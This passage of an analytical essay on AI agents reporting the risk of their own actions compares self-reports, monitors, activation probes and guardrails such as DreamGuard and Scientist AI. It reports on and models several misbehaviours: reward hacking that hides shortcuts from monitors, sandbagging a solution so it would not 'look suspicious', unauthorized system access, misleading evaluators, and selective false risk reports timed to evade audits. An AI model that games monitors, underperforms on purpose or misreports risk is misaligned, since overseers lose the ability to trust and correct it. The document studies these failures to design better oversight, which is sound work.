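Training will favor the disguised shortcut. The monitor has not changed, but it now misses 80% of the shortcuts the agent takes, up from 10%. A penalty above 5 would deter the disguised shortcut too, but no penalty deters a shortcut that the monitor never catches. The same selection effect misleads safety critics, but here training builds it into the agent's weights, even if the agent never plans to deceive.

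*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run wasn't part of any released model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training. But features of the solutions that go with cheating became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

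If the number of shortcuts also grew by about 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who monitored only the wording would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention cheating less often.

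Nobody had asked the model to report risk in its reasoning, but a self-assessment, like a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning, depends on the agent mentioning what it's about to do. If a monitor in this run had caught only the shortcuts the model mentioned, its miss rate would have more than tripled.

*Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Google as saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Google instead uses what the monitors find to fix the training environments and remove the shortcut. This is slower than adding a penalty, but it doesn't teach the model what the monitor looks for.

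The rule may be stricter than necessary. In some coding experiments, including a monitor's judgment of the agent's reasoning in the reward made agents both more capable and better behaved, as long as researchers optimized only lightly. With more optimization, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Developers have trouble telling when that point has come, because the monitor raises fewer alarms in both cases.

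Leaving the monitor out of the reward formula may not be enough either. If developers train an agent in an environment where a monitor blocks some actions, and a blocked agent can't finish its task, the agent gets more reward when it gets past the monitor. Approval then has a value, as in Lovén and Tarkoma's model, even though nobody deliberately gave it one. Developers could reduce that value by rewarding the agent for stopping or asking the user after a justified block. To find out whether the agent has learned to avoid harm or only to avoid triggering the monitor, they need a second check that wasn't used in training, such as directly inspecting what happened to the files.

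## Deliberate misreporting by a misaligned agent

A misaligned agent, one that pursues something its developers and users don't want, may deliberately understate a risk even if nobody rewards it for getting approval. Suppose the cleanup agent from the first section reports a risk of 0.0005 when the true risk is 0.005. The damage is the same whatever the cause, but the cause determines where the next false report will appear and what would correct it.

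| Cause | What the agent believes | Where it understates risk | Its report if approval didn't depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 0.0005 | Wherever it misunderstands the situation | 0.0005 |
| Habit taught by reward | Possibly 0.005, possibly nothing definite | On work like the work rewarded in training | About 0.0005 |
| False report chosen to reach a goal | 0.005 | Only where an honest report would block the goal | 0.005 |

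Developers can correct an honest error in an agent's risk estimate by giving the agent the missing facts. If the agent habitually misjudges risk, or is lenient toward its own work as ordinary models are, they can measure the bias and roughly adjust for it. An agent that misreports risk to reach a goal has no steady bias to measure, because it reports accurately the rest of the time.

### The argument and its premises

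The worry rests on four premises:

1. The agent wants an outcome that its overseers would block if they knew the risk.
2. It knows that its report helps decide whether the action runs.
3. It can tell the few reports that matter to its goal from the many that don't.
4. It can give a false report without revealing that it is false.

A misaligned agent does best by reporting risk honestly nearly all the time. Honest reports on routine work don't interfere with its goals, and they teach developers to trust its estimates, whereas a needless lie could lead to an investigation and retraining. Its reports therefore stay accurate until an honest one would keep it from achieving a goal.

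There is little evidence so far that models have long-term goals of their own. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception and no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). It found incidents in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and these served to finish the user's task.

But finishing the task can itself be an outcome that overseers would block. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers three of these incidents and a similar one at the UK AI Security Institute. The company blames its own operational security, as well as the models' motivated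 reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning does not fit any single row of the table, because an agent that talks itself into believing a command is harmless will sincerely report a low risk, but mostly when it wants to act.

The best evidence that models adapt to whoever judges them comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs) rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced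 a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted, and it often stated this choice explicitly in its written reasoning. Before it read any of the documents, it broke the promise at close to the 87% rate. The later versions also sided more with the grader on coding-style choices, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Training changed the model's behavior comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and leadership. So the training seems to have strengthened a tendency to follow the grader in particular.

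These versions of o3 were never released, and breaking a promise in a coding test differs from understating a risk. But the researchers count a monitor in everyday use as a kind of grader, so a model with this tendency might report risk honestly only while it believed honest reports earned approval. They distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal, such as avoiding modification, but their measure gives the same result for both. It therefore can't show whether a model has the kind of hidden goal assumed in the argument.

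To lie selectively, an agent also has to know which reports matter. An agent that can't recognize a dangerous deletion can't decide to lie about it, and the coding agents discussed earlier could hardly tell their good patches from their bad ones. This weakness seems to offer some protection, but probably not against planned harm, because an agent that has chosen an action for its harmful effect already knows the effect.

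Some models also recognize tests. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the user's preferences and the grader's as a test and submitted the code that the user wanted. A developer who saw only the submission would have concluded that the model prioritized users' preferences over graders'.

Models have also concealed what they did. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorized access to a test's answers, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese trade-press article on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Mythos 5 gave evaluators and users misleading impressions of how good or complete its work was.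 It also shut down a rival in a test where several agents competed in one workspace. Anthropic had designed these tests to provoke extreme behavior, so they don't show how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use.

The model that degraded its solution revealed what it was doing by writing down its reason, but developers can't count on models to do that. In targeted tests, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it.

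Pressure from an operator can also lead a model to make false statements. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompts (an operator's standing instructions) to assert things it knew to be false. A model like that could understate a risk without any goal of its own, because its instructions encouraged a low number.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the argument, in which a model misstates its conduct to finish a task or please a grader. Nobody has caught a released model giving accurate risk estimates for months in order to get one harmful action approved. But an agent that did this well would have a record much like an honest agent's.

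### What average calibration hides

Suppose an agent reports a risk of 0.1% for each of 10,000 actions. It is right about 9,999 of them, but the remaining action is certain to do harm. If every report were accurate, about 10 actions would do harm on average. Here the average is about 11. Chance alone would usually put an honest agent's total anywhere from 5 to 15, so an auditor wouldn't notice the extra one. The expected calibration error is only about 0.0001, and recalibration would raise every estimate, including the false one, from 0.1% to just 0.11%.

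Finding the false report requires audits, meaning investigations thorough enough to establish the true risk of an action. If a share q of reports is false and an auditor checks n reports at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/q. If one report in 10,000 is false, the auditor needs about 30,000 audits.

That assumes every audit exposes a false report and the agent can't tell an audit from real work. If an audit exposes a false report with probability d, and the agent recognizes a share s of audits and reports honestly in those, the number becomes

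n ≈ 3 / (q × d × (1 − s))

| Share of audits the agent recognizes | Audits needed if each exposes every false report | Audits needed if each exposes half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 50% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| 90% | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 99% | 3 million | 6 million |

If the agent recognizes every audit, no number of audits will reveal its misreporting. Auditors can avoid this problem by sampling real actions after they have run, since the agent can't know in advance which ones they will pick. But by then, the actions may already have caused harm.

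Auditors need far fewer audits if they focus on actions the agent has a reason to lie about, which excludes routine file searches. If all the agent's false reports concern the 1% of actions that could do serious damage, one in 100 reports on those actions is false, and about 300 audits are enough. The auditors have to select these actions by how much harm they could do, without using the agent's risk estimates. Otherwise the agent could keep an action out of the sample by giving it a low estimate.

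The search for the four unauthorized-access incidents shows how rare such events can be, and that a visible trace helps in finding them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts that also had internet access. After finding the fourth incident in that set, the company searched about 481 million transcripts. It first flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

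Four cases in 481 million is about one in 120 million, so a random sample of 30,000 transcripts would have had about a 0.025% chance of including any of them. The search worked because a connection to the internet leaves an address that software can find. A false risk estimate is a plausible number, so a search would have to compare each estimate with evidence about what the action could do.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

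A developer that can't rule out hidden goals by auditing has to rely on a broader argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about, but only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would mitigate the catastrophic harm if a model did have one. The case for safety therefore depends heavily on there being no such misalignment. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. It rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February.

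METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

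The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The conclusion is unflattering to Anthropic's methods, so the veto probably didn't soften it much. A judgment that rests on a model's limited capabilities has to be repeated for each new model, because a more capable one could satisfy premises that today's models don't.

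A lack of known incidents may prove little about a model's safety. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. The fourth unauthorized-access incident involved an early version of that model and had happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. It occurred in a test, so it doesn't contradict METR's point about public use, but it shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for months.

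### Whether a separate model escapes the problem

If a goal is stored in a model's weights, a second copy of the model has the same goal. The copy may give the same false estimate without communicating with the first, because it can work out which answer would serve that goal.

A weaker or older model is less likely to share the agent's goal, but it may fail to recognize the harm. Suppose a copy of the agent misses 5% of accidental harms and every deliberate one, while an older model misses 30% of both. If 10 of 1,000 harmful actions are deliberate, the copy misses about 60 and the older model 300. But if an accidental harm counts as 1 unit of damage and a deliberate one as 100, the actions the copy misses do about 1,050 units of damage and those the older model misses do about 600. These figures may overstate the older model's performance, since a capable agent trying to do harm could choose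 actions that a weaker model wouldn't understand.

One possible compromise is to estimate risk with a version of the acting model saved earlier in training. The early version of o3 was much less sensitive to the grader than the late one, so an earlier version might be a more trustworthy estimator. It would also be less capable, and nobody has tested such a version as a risk estimator.

An estimator from another developer is less likely to share the acting model's specific goal, but similar training could give it a similar desire for approval. If its developers reward it for correctly predicting harm, a desire for reward would push it toward accuracy, though less so for harms they can't verify.

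### A predictor without goals

Researchers have long considered confining an AI to answering questions, a design they call an oracle. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) notes that an oracle with goals can still affect the world through its answers, for example by persuading people to give it more control. The paper suggests limiting the oracle to a short list of answers believed to be safe. This helps against persuasion, but not against misreporting by a model that decides whether an action may proceed, because a false "safe" is enough to let a harmful action through.

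Bengio and colleagues instead want to build an estimator that has no goal to lie for. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues start with an idealized reasoner that assigns a probability to every theory of how the world works and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. If one of the theories is true, its probability is unlikely to collapse. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times:

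P(true theory | evidence) ≥ δ × P(true theory at the start)

The reasoner can therefore choose a threshold α below the right-hand side, keep every theory whose current probability is at least α, and report the highest risk that any of them predicts. The true risk is no higher than that unless the unlikely collapse has happened.

The folder from the first section has a threshold of 0.001. Under one theory, it contains only copies, and the risk of deleting it is 0.0001. Under another, it contains links to live files, and the risk is 0.9. Given the evidence, the links theory has a probability of only 0.0005. The average risk is then about 0.00055, so an ordinary gate runs the deletion. If the true theory started with a probability of at least 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0005, so the reasoner can set α at 0.0004. It then keeps the links theory and reports a risk of 0.9, and the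 gate blocks the deletion.

With this caution, any far-fetched theory that stays above α can also block harmless work. The guarantee fails if the reasoner never considered links. No computer can carry out the exact calculation over all theories of the real world.

The later proposal, Scientist AI, trains a neural network called the Predictor to approximate this kind of reasoning. Bengio and colleagues first rewrite the training data so that most text counts as evidence that somebody said something. "This folder is safe to delete" becomes "an agent wrote that this folder is safe to delete", and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the folder is safe to delete. It therefore treats the acting model's assurance as a statement to explain, and one possible explanation is that the model gave it to get the action approved.

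The Predictor's estimates feed a guardrail, which compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains. The odds rise about tenfold whether acting raises the risk from 0.1% to 1% or from one in 10 million to one in a million. A guardrail with a single limit on this ratio would treat the two actions alike, whereas a B/H threshold of 0.001 would block the first and allow the second.

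A neural network could still turn out to be dishonest by accident. The safety argument is that this is improbable, and it leads to a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, among networks with random starting weights. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is probably tiny because understatements must be coordinated to be dangerous, and that C is probably modest because training doesn't score predictions by their consequences. Reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes would directly favor Predictors that steer events, and C could then be very large.

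### Objections to the goal-free predictor

The numbers in the bound are the main weakness. Bengio and colleagues give reasons why C and R should be small, but developers would need evidence about an actual training process. The paper also lists requirements for rewriting the training data, but doesn't give a finished method.

The argument covers only harms that need many coordinated false estimates, or very large ones. The paper explicitly excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so the guarantee would not cover a single innocent error about the 614 junctions. The paper also excludes hostile queries, but the agent chooses which actions the Predictor judges. An agent that searches for low estimates will tend to find the Predictor's honest mistakes, just as it tends to find a safety critic's. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component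 and calls for independent verification and operational controls around it.

Another objection is that a network's answers might not reflect what it has learned. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor can break its reasoning into explicit statements and assign a probability to each. Training penalizes inconsistency among these probabilities, so a false conclusion would have to fit with the rest. They concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the network could hold information it never expresses in words.

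The ban on feedback would also be awkward in practice. Developers normally compare two versions of a monitor in real use and keep the one that let fewer harmful actions through. The Predictor's design forbids this because it would select a version by its consequences. Developers could add the incidents to later training data, but they couldn't use them to choose between the current versions. A company under pressure to quickly fix a monitor that misses harmful actions would be tempted to break this rule.

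*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that a Scientist AI could in principle guard any agent, however its developers built it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) disputes this. It argues that a filter less capable than the model it protects can't reliably block every harmful prompt, and that if the filter is just as capable, it's unclear why anyone would use the untrusted model. The second argument is less convincing, because an agent trained to write software or run experiments may be more useful for that work than a model trained only to predict, and because for some tasks judging an action is easier than choosing it. The first argument identifies a real limit on guarding a much more capable agent, though a guard that reviews actions has evidence about their effects that a prompt filter lacks.

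*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) raises a more general objection. It proves that any program that labels every agent safe or unsafe is wrong about at least one, by constructing an agent that always does the opposite of what the program predicts. This rules out a perfect predictor, but it doesn't show how often a good one would be wrong about the agents people build. The mistakes could also all be false alarms, as they would be for a program that labeled every agent unsafe. A cautious estimator can therefore still avoid missing unsafe agents if its operators accept enough blocked work.

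## Cost, delay and using both sources together

The evidence so far mostly favors an estimate from outside the agent, but producing one costs money. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a monitor as capable as the agent can double the computing bill if it reviews everything.

The agent also has to wait for each check. *DreamGuard* measured this delay for two guardrails that reason in text before each action. GuardAgent took 5 to 7 seconds per call, and SafePred took 7 to 19. At 6 seconds each, 200 checks add 20 minutes to a session.

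False alarms add up over a task, as misses do over repeated attempts. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks and a 64% chance over twenty. If checks are independent, even auto mode's 0.4% rate would interrupt about 18% of harmless sessions with 50 checked commands.

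Training and upkeep also take work. An operator needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks to certify with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps false alarms to 5% of harmless tasks, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. One of Gao's four tests had only 23, too few to certify even a 10% false-alarm limit. The operator also has to repeat some of this work whenever the agent, its tools or its tasks change.

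### When a check pays

Compared with running an action unchecked, a check pays if

p × d × H > c + (1 − p) × a × F

- p and H are the probability and size of the harm, as before.
- d is the share of harmful actions that the check catches.
- c is the cost of the check, including the wait.
- a is the false-alarm rate, and F is the cost of one false alarm.

Suppose a check costs 2 cents, catches 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and each false alarm costs $2 of somebody's time.

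| | Routine edit | Database deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 0.1% | 1% |
| Size of harm | $20 | $100,000 |
| Expected harm prevented | $0.018 | $900 |
| Cost of check and false alarms | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

The check is justified for the edit only if the risk is above about 0.2%, but for the deletion a risk of one in two million is enough. An operator therefore doesn't need a good risk estimate to decide whether to check a database deletion, because the possible harm is so large. The operator can usually tell from the type of command that the harm could be large, without asking the agent.

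The comparison leaves out the option of declining the action. After the deletion passes the check, its risk is still about 0.1%, an expected loss of $102. If the deletion would save $50 in storage fees, the agent shouldn't run it. A fresh backup would help more than a second opinion, because it lowers H.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, examine when an agent should check a fact stored in an earlier session before relying on it. In their example, an agent might send some printed documents to a shipping address saved sixty days ago without checking it, but not a valuable parcel. They show that a check has value only if its result can change what the agent does.

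Suppose the address has a 10% chance of being out of date, a check gives the right answer 90% of the time, and declining counts as a loss of 1. The chance that the address is out of date falls to 1.2% if the check confirms it and rises to 50% if the check contradicts it.

- If a wrong shipment costs less than 2, the agent should ship even after a contradiction, so the check is worthless.
- If it costs more than 82, the agent should decline even after a confirmation, so the check is worthless again.
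- In between, the check can pay if it is cheap enough.

With a check that is right 99% of the time, the upper limit rises from 82 to about 890. For the most harmful actions, a cheap and fairly accurate check may waste money, and the operator should either use a better one or decline the action.

### Checking in two stages

An operator can cut the cost by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap check flags. The average cost per action is

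c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ the cost of the expensive one and f the share flagged. If the cheap check costs 0.1 cents, the expensive one 2 cents and f is 10%, the average is 0.3 cents. The same formula gives the average wait, although a flagged action still waits for both checks. Auto mode's two-stage classifier is built this way.

When harmful actions are rare, f is close to the cheap check's false-alarm rate. Raising that rate from 1% to 20% increases the average cost in the example from 0.12 to 0.5 cents, which is still a quarter of the cost of running the expensive check every time. The operator should usually accept the extra cost, because the expensive check can't catch a harmful action that the cheap check fails to flag.

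### An expensive check with uneven results

The cost rule assumes that the operator knows d, the share of harm that the check catches. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, show how much this can vary. They studied guardrails in which a language model predicts the consequences of a proposed action, and compared three ways of using the predictions:

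- No prediction: the agent relies on its own judgment.
- Informed: the agent may consult the predictor and may ignore the answer.
- Constrained: the predictor assesses every eligible action before it runs. If the gate blocks the action, the agent revises it and the predictor assesses the new version.

Four models served as agents in digital office work and in simulated household chores. Each cell gives the results without prediction, informed and constrained.

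| Agent | Office work: score for respecting limits (0–100) | Chores: finished and confirmed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 23% / 24% / 22% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 20% / 20% / 33% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 28% / 29% / 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 28% / 22% / 26% |

In office work, constrained prediction improved all four agents' compliance with limits on tools and data by 3 to 10 points. In household tasks, it clearly helped only Gemini. It also reduced task completion in office work for three of the four agents, by up to 8 points.

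Optional advice from the predictor did little to improve safety. The agents consulted it in 25% to 47% of office tasks and in at most 16% of chores. In office tasks, they changed their next action after about 90% of consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was at most 20%.

The constrained arrangement used about 850,000 tokens per office task, 6.31 times as many as the agent used without predictions. For chores, it used 3.15 times as many. Repeated predictions, repeated copies of the history and the agent's revisions all add to the total.

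By default the predictor ran on the same model as the agent, so both could have had the same blind spots. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept Qwen as the agent in office work and tried two other models as predictors. Constrained prediction raised the score by 2.7 points with Gemini and 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 8.3 when Qwen was also the predictor. This is some evidence that a different model doesn't always make a better checker. But it comes from one agent on one benchmark, and the scores without prediction also differed by up to two points between configurations.

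The researchers also tested five kinds of damage to the predictions. When they replaced the predictor's explanation with irrelevant text, Qwen's score surprisingly rose by another 3.5 points, although task completion fell by 10.5. This doesn't show that the predictions are unimportant. In four of the five kinds of damage, including this one, the agent lost only the reasons, and the gate still received the predictor's original verdict on whether the action was risky. The protection therefore seems to have come mostly from blocking the action and making the agent try again.

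In the remaining test they also reversed the verdict, so the gate tended to block what the predictor considered safe. The score for respecting limits was 90.1, higher than with correct predictions, but task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that completes few tasks has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score means little without the completion rate.

Accurate evidence about one action was also not enough to keep the agent from breaking rules later in the task. When the researchers ran each proposed action in a sandbox and reported what happened, Qwen scored 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions. Predictions that looked further ahead were less reliable. Several models detected a much smaller share of risky actions beyond the current one, though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable because most actions were harmless.

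### DreamGuard's compressed history

Much of this cost comes from rereading a growing history. *DreamGuard* instead keeps a summary of the session as a fixed-size set of numbers, so the hundredth action costs about as much to check as the first. It works as follows:

1. A frozen language model with 4 billion parameters turns the text of the session into numbers.
2. A small recurrent network (one that carries a running state from step to step) updates the summary.
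3. The network predicts what the summary will look like after the proposed action.
4. Two small predictors score that future state, one for immediate harm and one for risk that has built up over several steps.

The second score is for cases where each step looks routine, such as an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link. In training, a step k steps before the first hazardous action gets a target of e^(−(k − 1)/ρ), where ρ sets how quickly the target shrinks as k grows. This works much like the discount factor in a safety critic, so the score isn't a calibrated probability either. The labels came from rules, a language model and two human reviewers, whereas a critic works backward from observed failures.

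DreamGuard smooths the second score in two ways and combines the results with the first score. Leaving out the weights, the formula is

S = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

With scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, S is 0.62, so several weak signals can combine into a strong one. The developers set the threshold using the highest S in each harmless session, so the false-alarm limit applies to whole sessions. This avoids the build-up that Gao describes.

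DreamGuard took an average of 25 milliseconds per call, or 5 seconds for 200 checks. On held-out sessions from the benchmark used for training, it flagged 96.3% of harmful sessions and 3.7% of harmless ones. On three other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, it flagged 74% to 77% of harmful sessions and 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4% of harmless ones. At $2 per false alarm, the highest of these false-alarm rates costs an average of 59 cents per harmless session, about the same as 29 of the 2-cent checks in the earlier example. False alarms can therefore make even a fast guard expensive if nobody recalibrates it for the work at hand.

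### Probes on the agent's activations

A probe is cheaper still, because the agent has already done most of the computing. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on them. In its simplest form, it averages the activations from one layer into a list x and computes

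score = σ(w · x + b)

with learned weights w and b and the same sigmoid function σ as in the phone agent's monitor.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B to recognize conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. The training examples were synthetic, but the probes were tested on other, mostly real text. Their average AUROC there was above 0.91, similar to that of monitors built on medium-sized language models, and they used about a millionth of the computation.

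At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend probes as a first stage. In one combination, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model reviewed only the 40% of cases the probe was least certain about. The pair did as well as the model alone reviewing every case. Since c₁ is close to zero, the cost was about 0.4 × c₂.

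These probes detect something closer to H than to p. A dangerous topic raises the score even if the agent is handling it well. Wording can also cause errors. One probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash only the 8% of cases with middling probe scores gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe decided the clear cases itself, so it could block requests as well as allow them. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

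Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Averaging scores over a long text can hide one harmful passage, so some of their designs use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text instead. These changes helped with long prompts but not much against attackers who adapt to the probe.

Those probes screened what users wrote. Results from tests on agents are more mixed. *Goal-Drift Probes* predicted three steps in advance that a small agent would fail a simulated household task, with an AUROC of 0.989. But in Gao's tests, AUROC was a poor guide to how well a probe would work as an alarm. On agents that had read an attacker's instructions, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 unsafe cases at the threshold set for 5% false alarms. When Gao set another probe's threshold for 10% false alarms, the actual rate was 18.7%.

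### Why a probe is only partly separate

A probe estimates risk from the agent's activations, so the agent doesn't choose the output as it would in a self-report. An agent under pressure to finish its task may write a low risk estimate, but the probe doesn't use that estimate directly. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) found that a small agent's activations helped predict whether it would obey an attacker up to two steps before it did so, with an AUROC of 0.85. Asking the same model how likely it was to comply didn't reliably give the same warning.

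But the probe isn't independent of the agent either, because activations are computed from the agent's input and can't contain any fact that the input lacks. Gao states formally that once you know the model's full input, its activations add no further information about the outcome. They can only make some of the information in the input easier to extract. For example, a probe can't detect that a folder contains links to live files if nothing in the session shows it.

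The text may also be enough without the activations. In Sinha's test, a simple classifier that counted words and word pairs in the visible text had an AUROC of 0.855, about the same as the probe's 0.853. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that removing the text that revealed a behavior lowered probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

Sinha also found that a probe trained to separate unsafe sessions from all others mostly learned to detect the presence of an attacker's text, whether or not the agent obeyed it. The probe became useful for predicting the agent's behavior only after Sinha trained it on attacked sessions alone. A risk probe could fail in the same way, by detecting the word "delete" without distinguishing safe deletions from harmful ones.

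Some designs combine probing with asking. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds a short question to the agent's stored conversation, takes the activations and then removes the question. This avoids processing the whole session again, as does asking for a self-assessment in the same conversation. Models' leniency toward their own earlier actions might also affect the activations, so a developer would have to test for it on actions the agent actually took.

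Probes take little compute, so it is also practical to run a separate one for each kind of harm. *GateWatch* (2026) describes a stress test with 1,000 probes running at once. A developer who replaces the agent's model would have to retrain all of them, because the new model's activations would differ.

### Using the agent's estimate as a trigger

The agent's own estimate takes little compute, so an operator could use it as the first stage and call the monitor only when the agent reports a risk. But the monitor would then never check risky actions that the agent mistakes for safe ones.

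In the example from the discussion of correlated errors, the agent recognizes 800 of 1,000 harmful actions and misjudges the other 200. The monitor would catch 780 of the 800 and 120 of the 200. If the agent sometimes proposes actions that it recognizes as harmful, as several models did in earlier tests, all 1,000 reach the gate.

| Arrangement | Stopped if the agent reports honestly | Stopped if it never reports a risk |
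|---|---|---|
| The agent's report alone decides | 800 | 0 |
| The agent's report triggers the monitor | 780 | 0 |
| The monitor reviews everything and ignores the report | 900 | 900 |
| The monitor reviews everything and the report can only add a block | 920 | 900 |

The trigger arrangement is the worst of the four at catching harm, even with an honest agent. Its advantage is that the monitor can clear some of the agent's false alarms. An operator who wants the savings should let the agent's report trigger additional checks, but should check certain types of action, such as deletions outside the project, whatever the agent reports.

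### Self-reports as one input among several

An operator can also use the agent's confidence as one input to a risk estimate and learn from past outcomes how much weight to give it. Wang and colleagues' AMV-Guard does this when estimating the probability that a remembered fact is wrong. Its inputs include the fact's age, how trustworthy its source is, how many other records support or contradict it, and the model's stated confidence. AMV-Guard combines them with a logistic regression, then calibrates the result on separate data.

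Using raw confidence, the gate triggered no checks and let harmful actions through in 66% of all test cases. Using the calibrated estimate, it blocked every harmful action, still ran every safe one, and used an average of 1.17 units of checking per case. The expected calibration error fell from 0.319 to 0.082. About two thirds of the proposed actions were harmful, far more than in ordinary work. The comparison also doesn't separate the value of the stated confidence from that of the other inputs.

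The results were weaker when the researchers moved the core of the system to a different set of simulated apps and recalibrated it there. Harmful actions got through in 7.9% of cases, compared with 18.9% when every action ran. The gate allowed only 71% of safe actions.

When a fixed rule and the language model both supply a confidence for the same fact, AMV-Guard keeps the higher one. This is risky because an overconfident model can override a rule that gives a lower confidence. The later calibration may correct for this on average, but not for an agent that misreports only in the few cases that matter to its goals. The predictor would have learned from thousands of honest reports to associate high confidence with low risk, so it would lower its risk estimate in exactly the cases the agent misreports.

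### Letting the report raise the estimate but never lower it

A stricter rule guards against this:

risk used by the gate = the higher of the outside estimate and the agent's estimate

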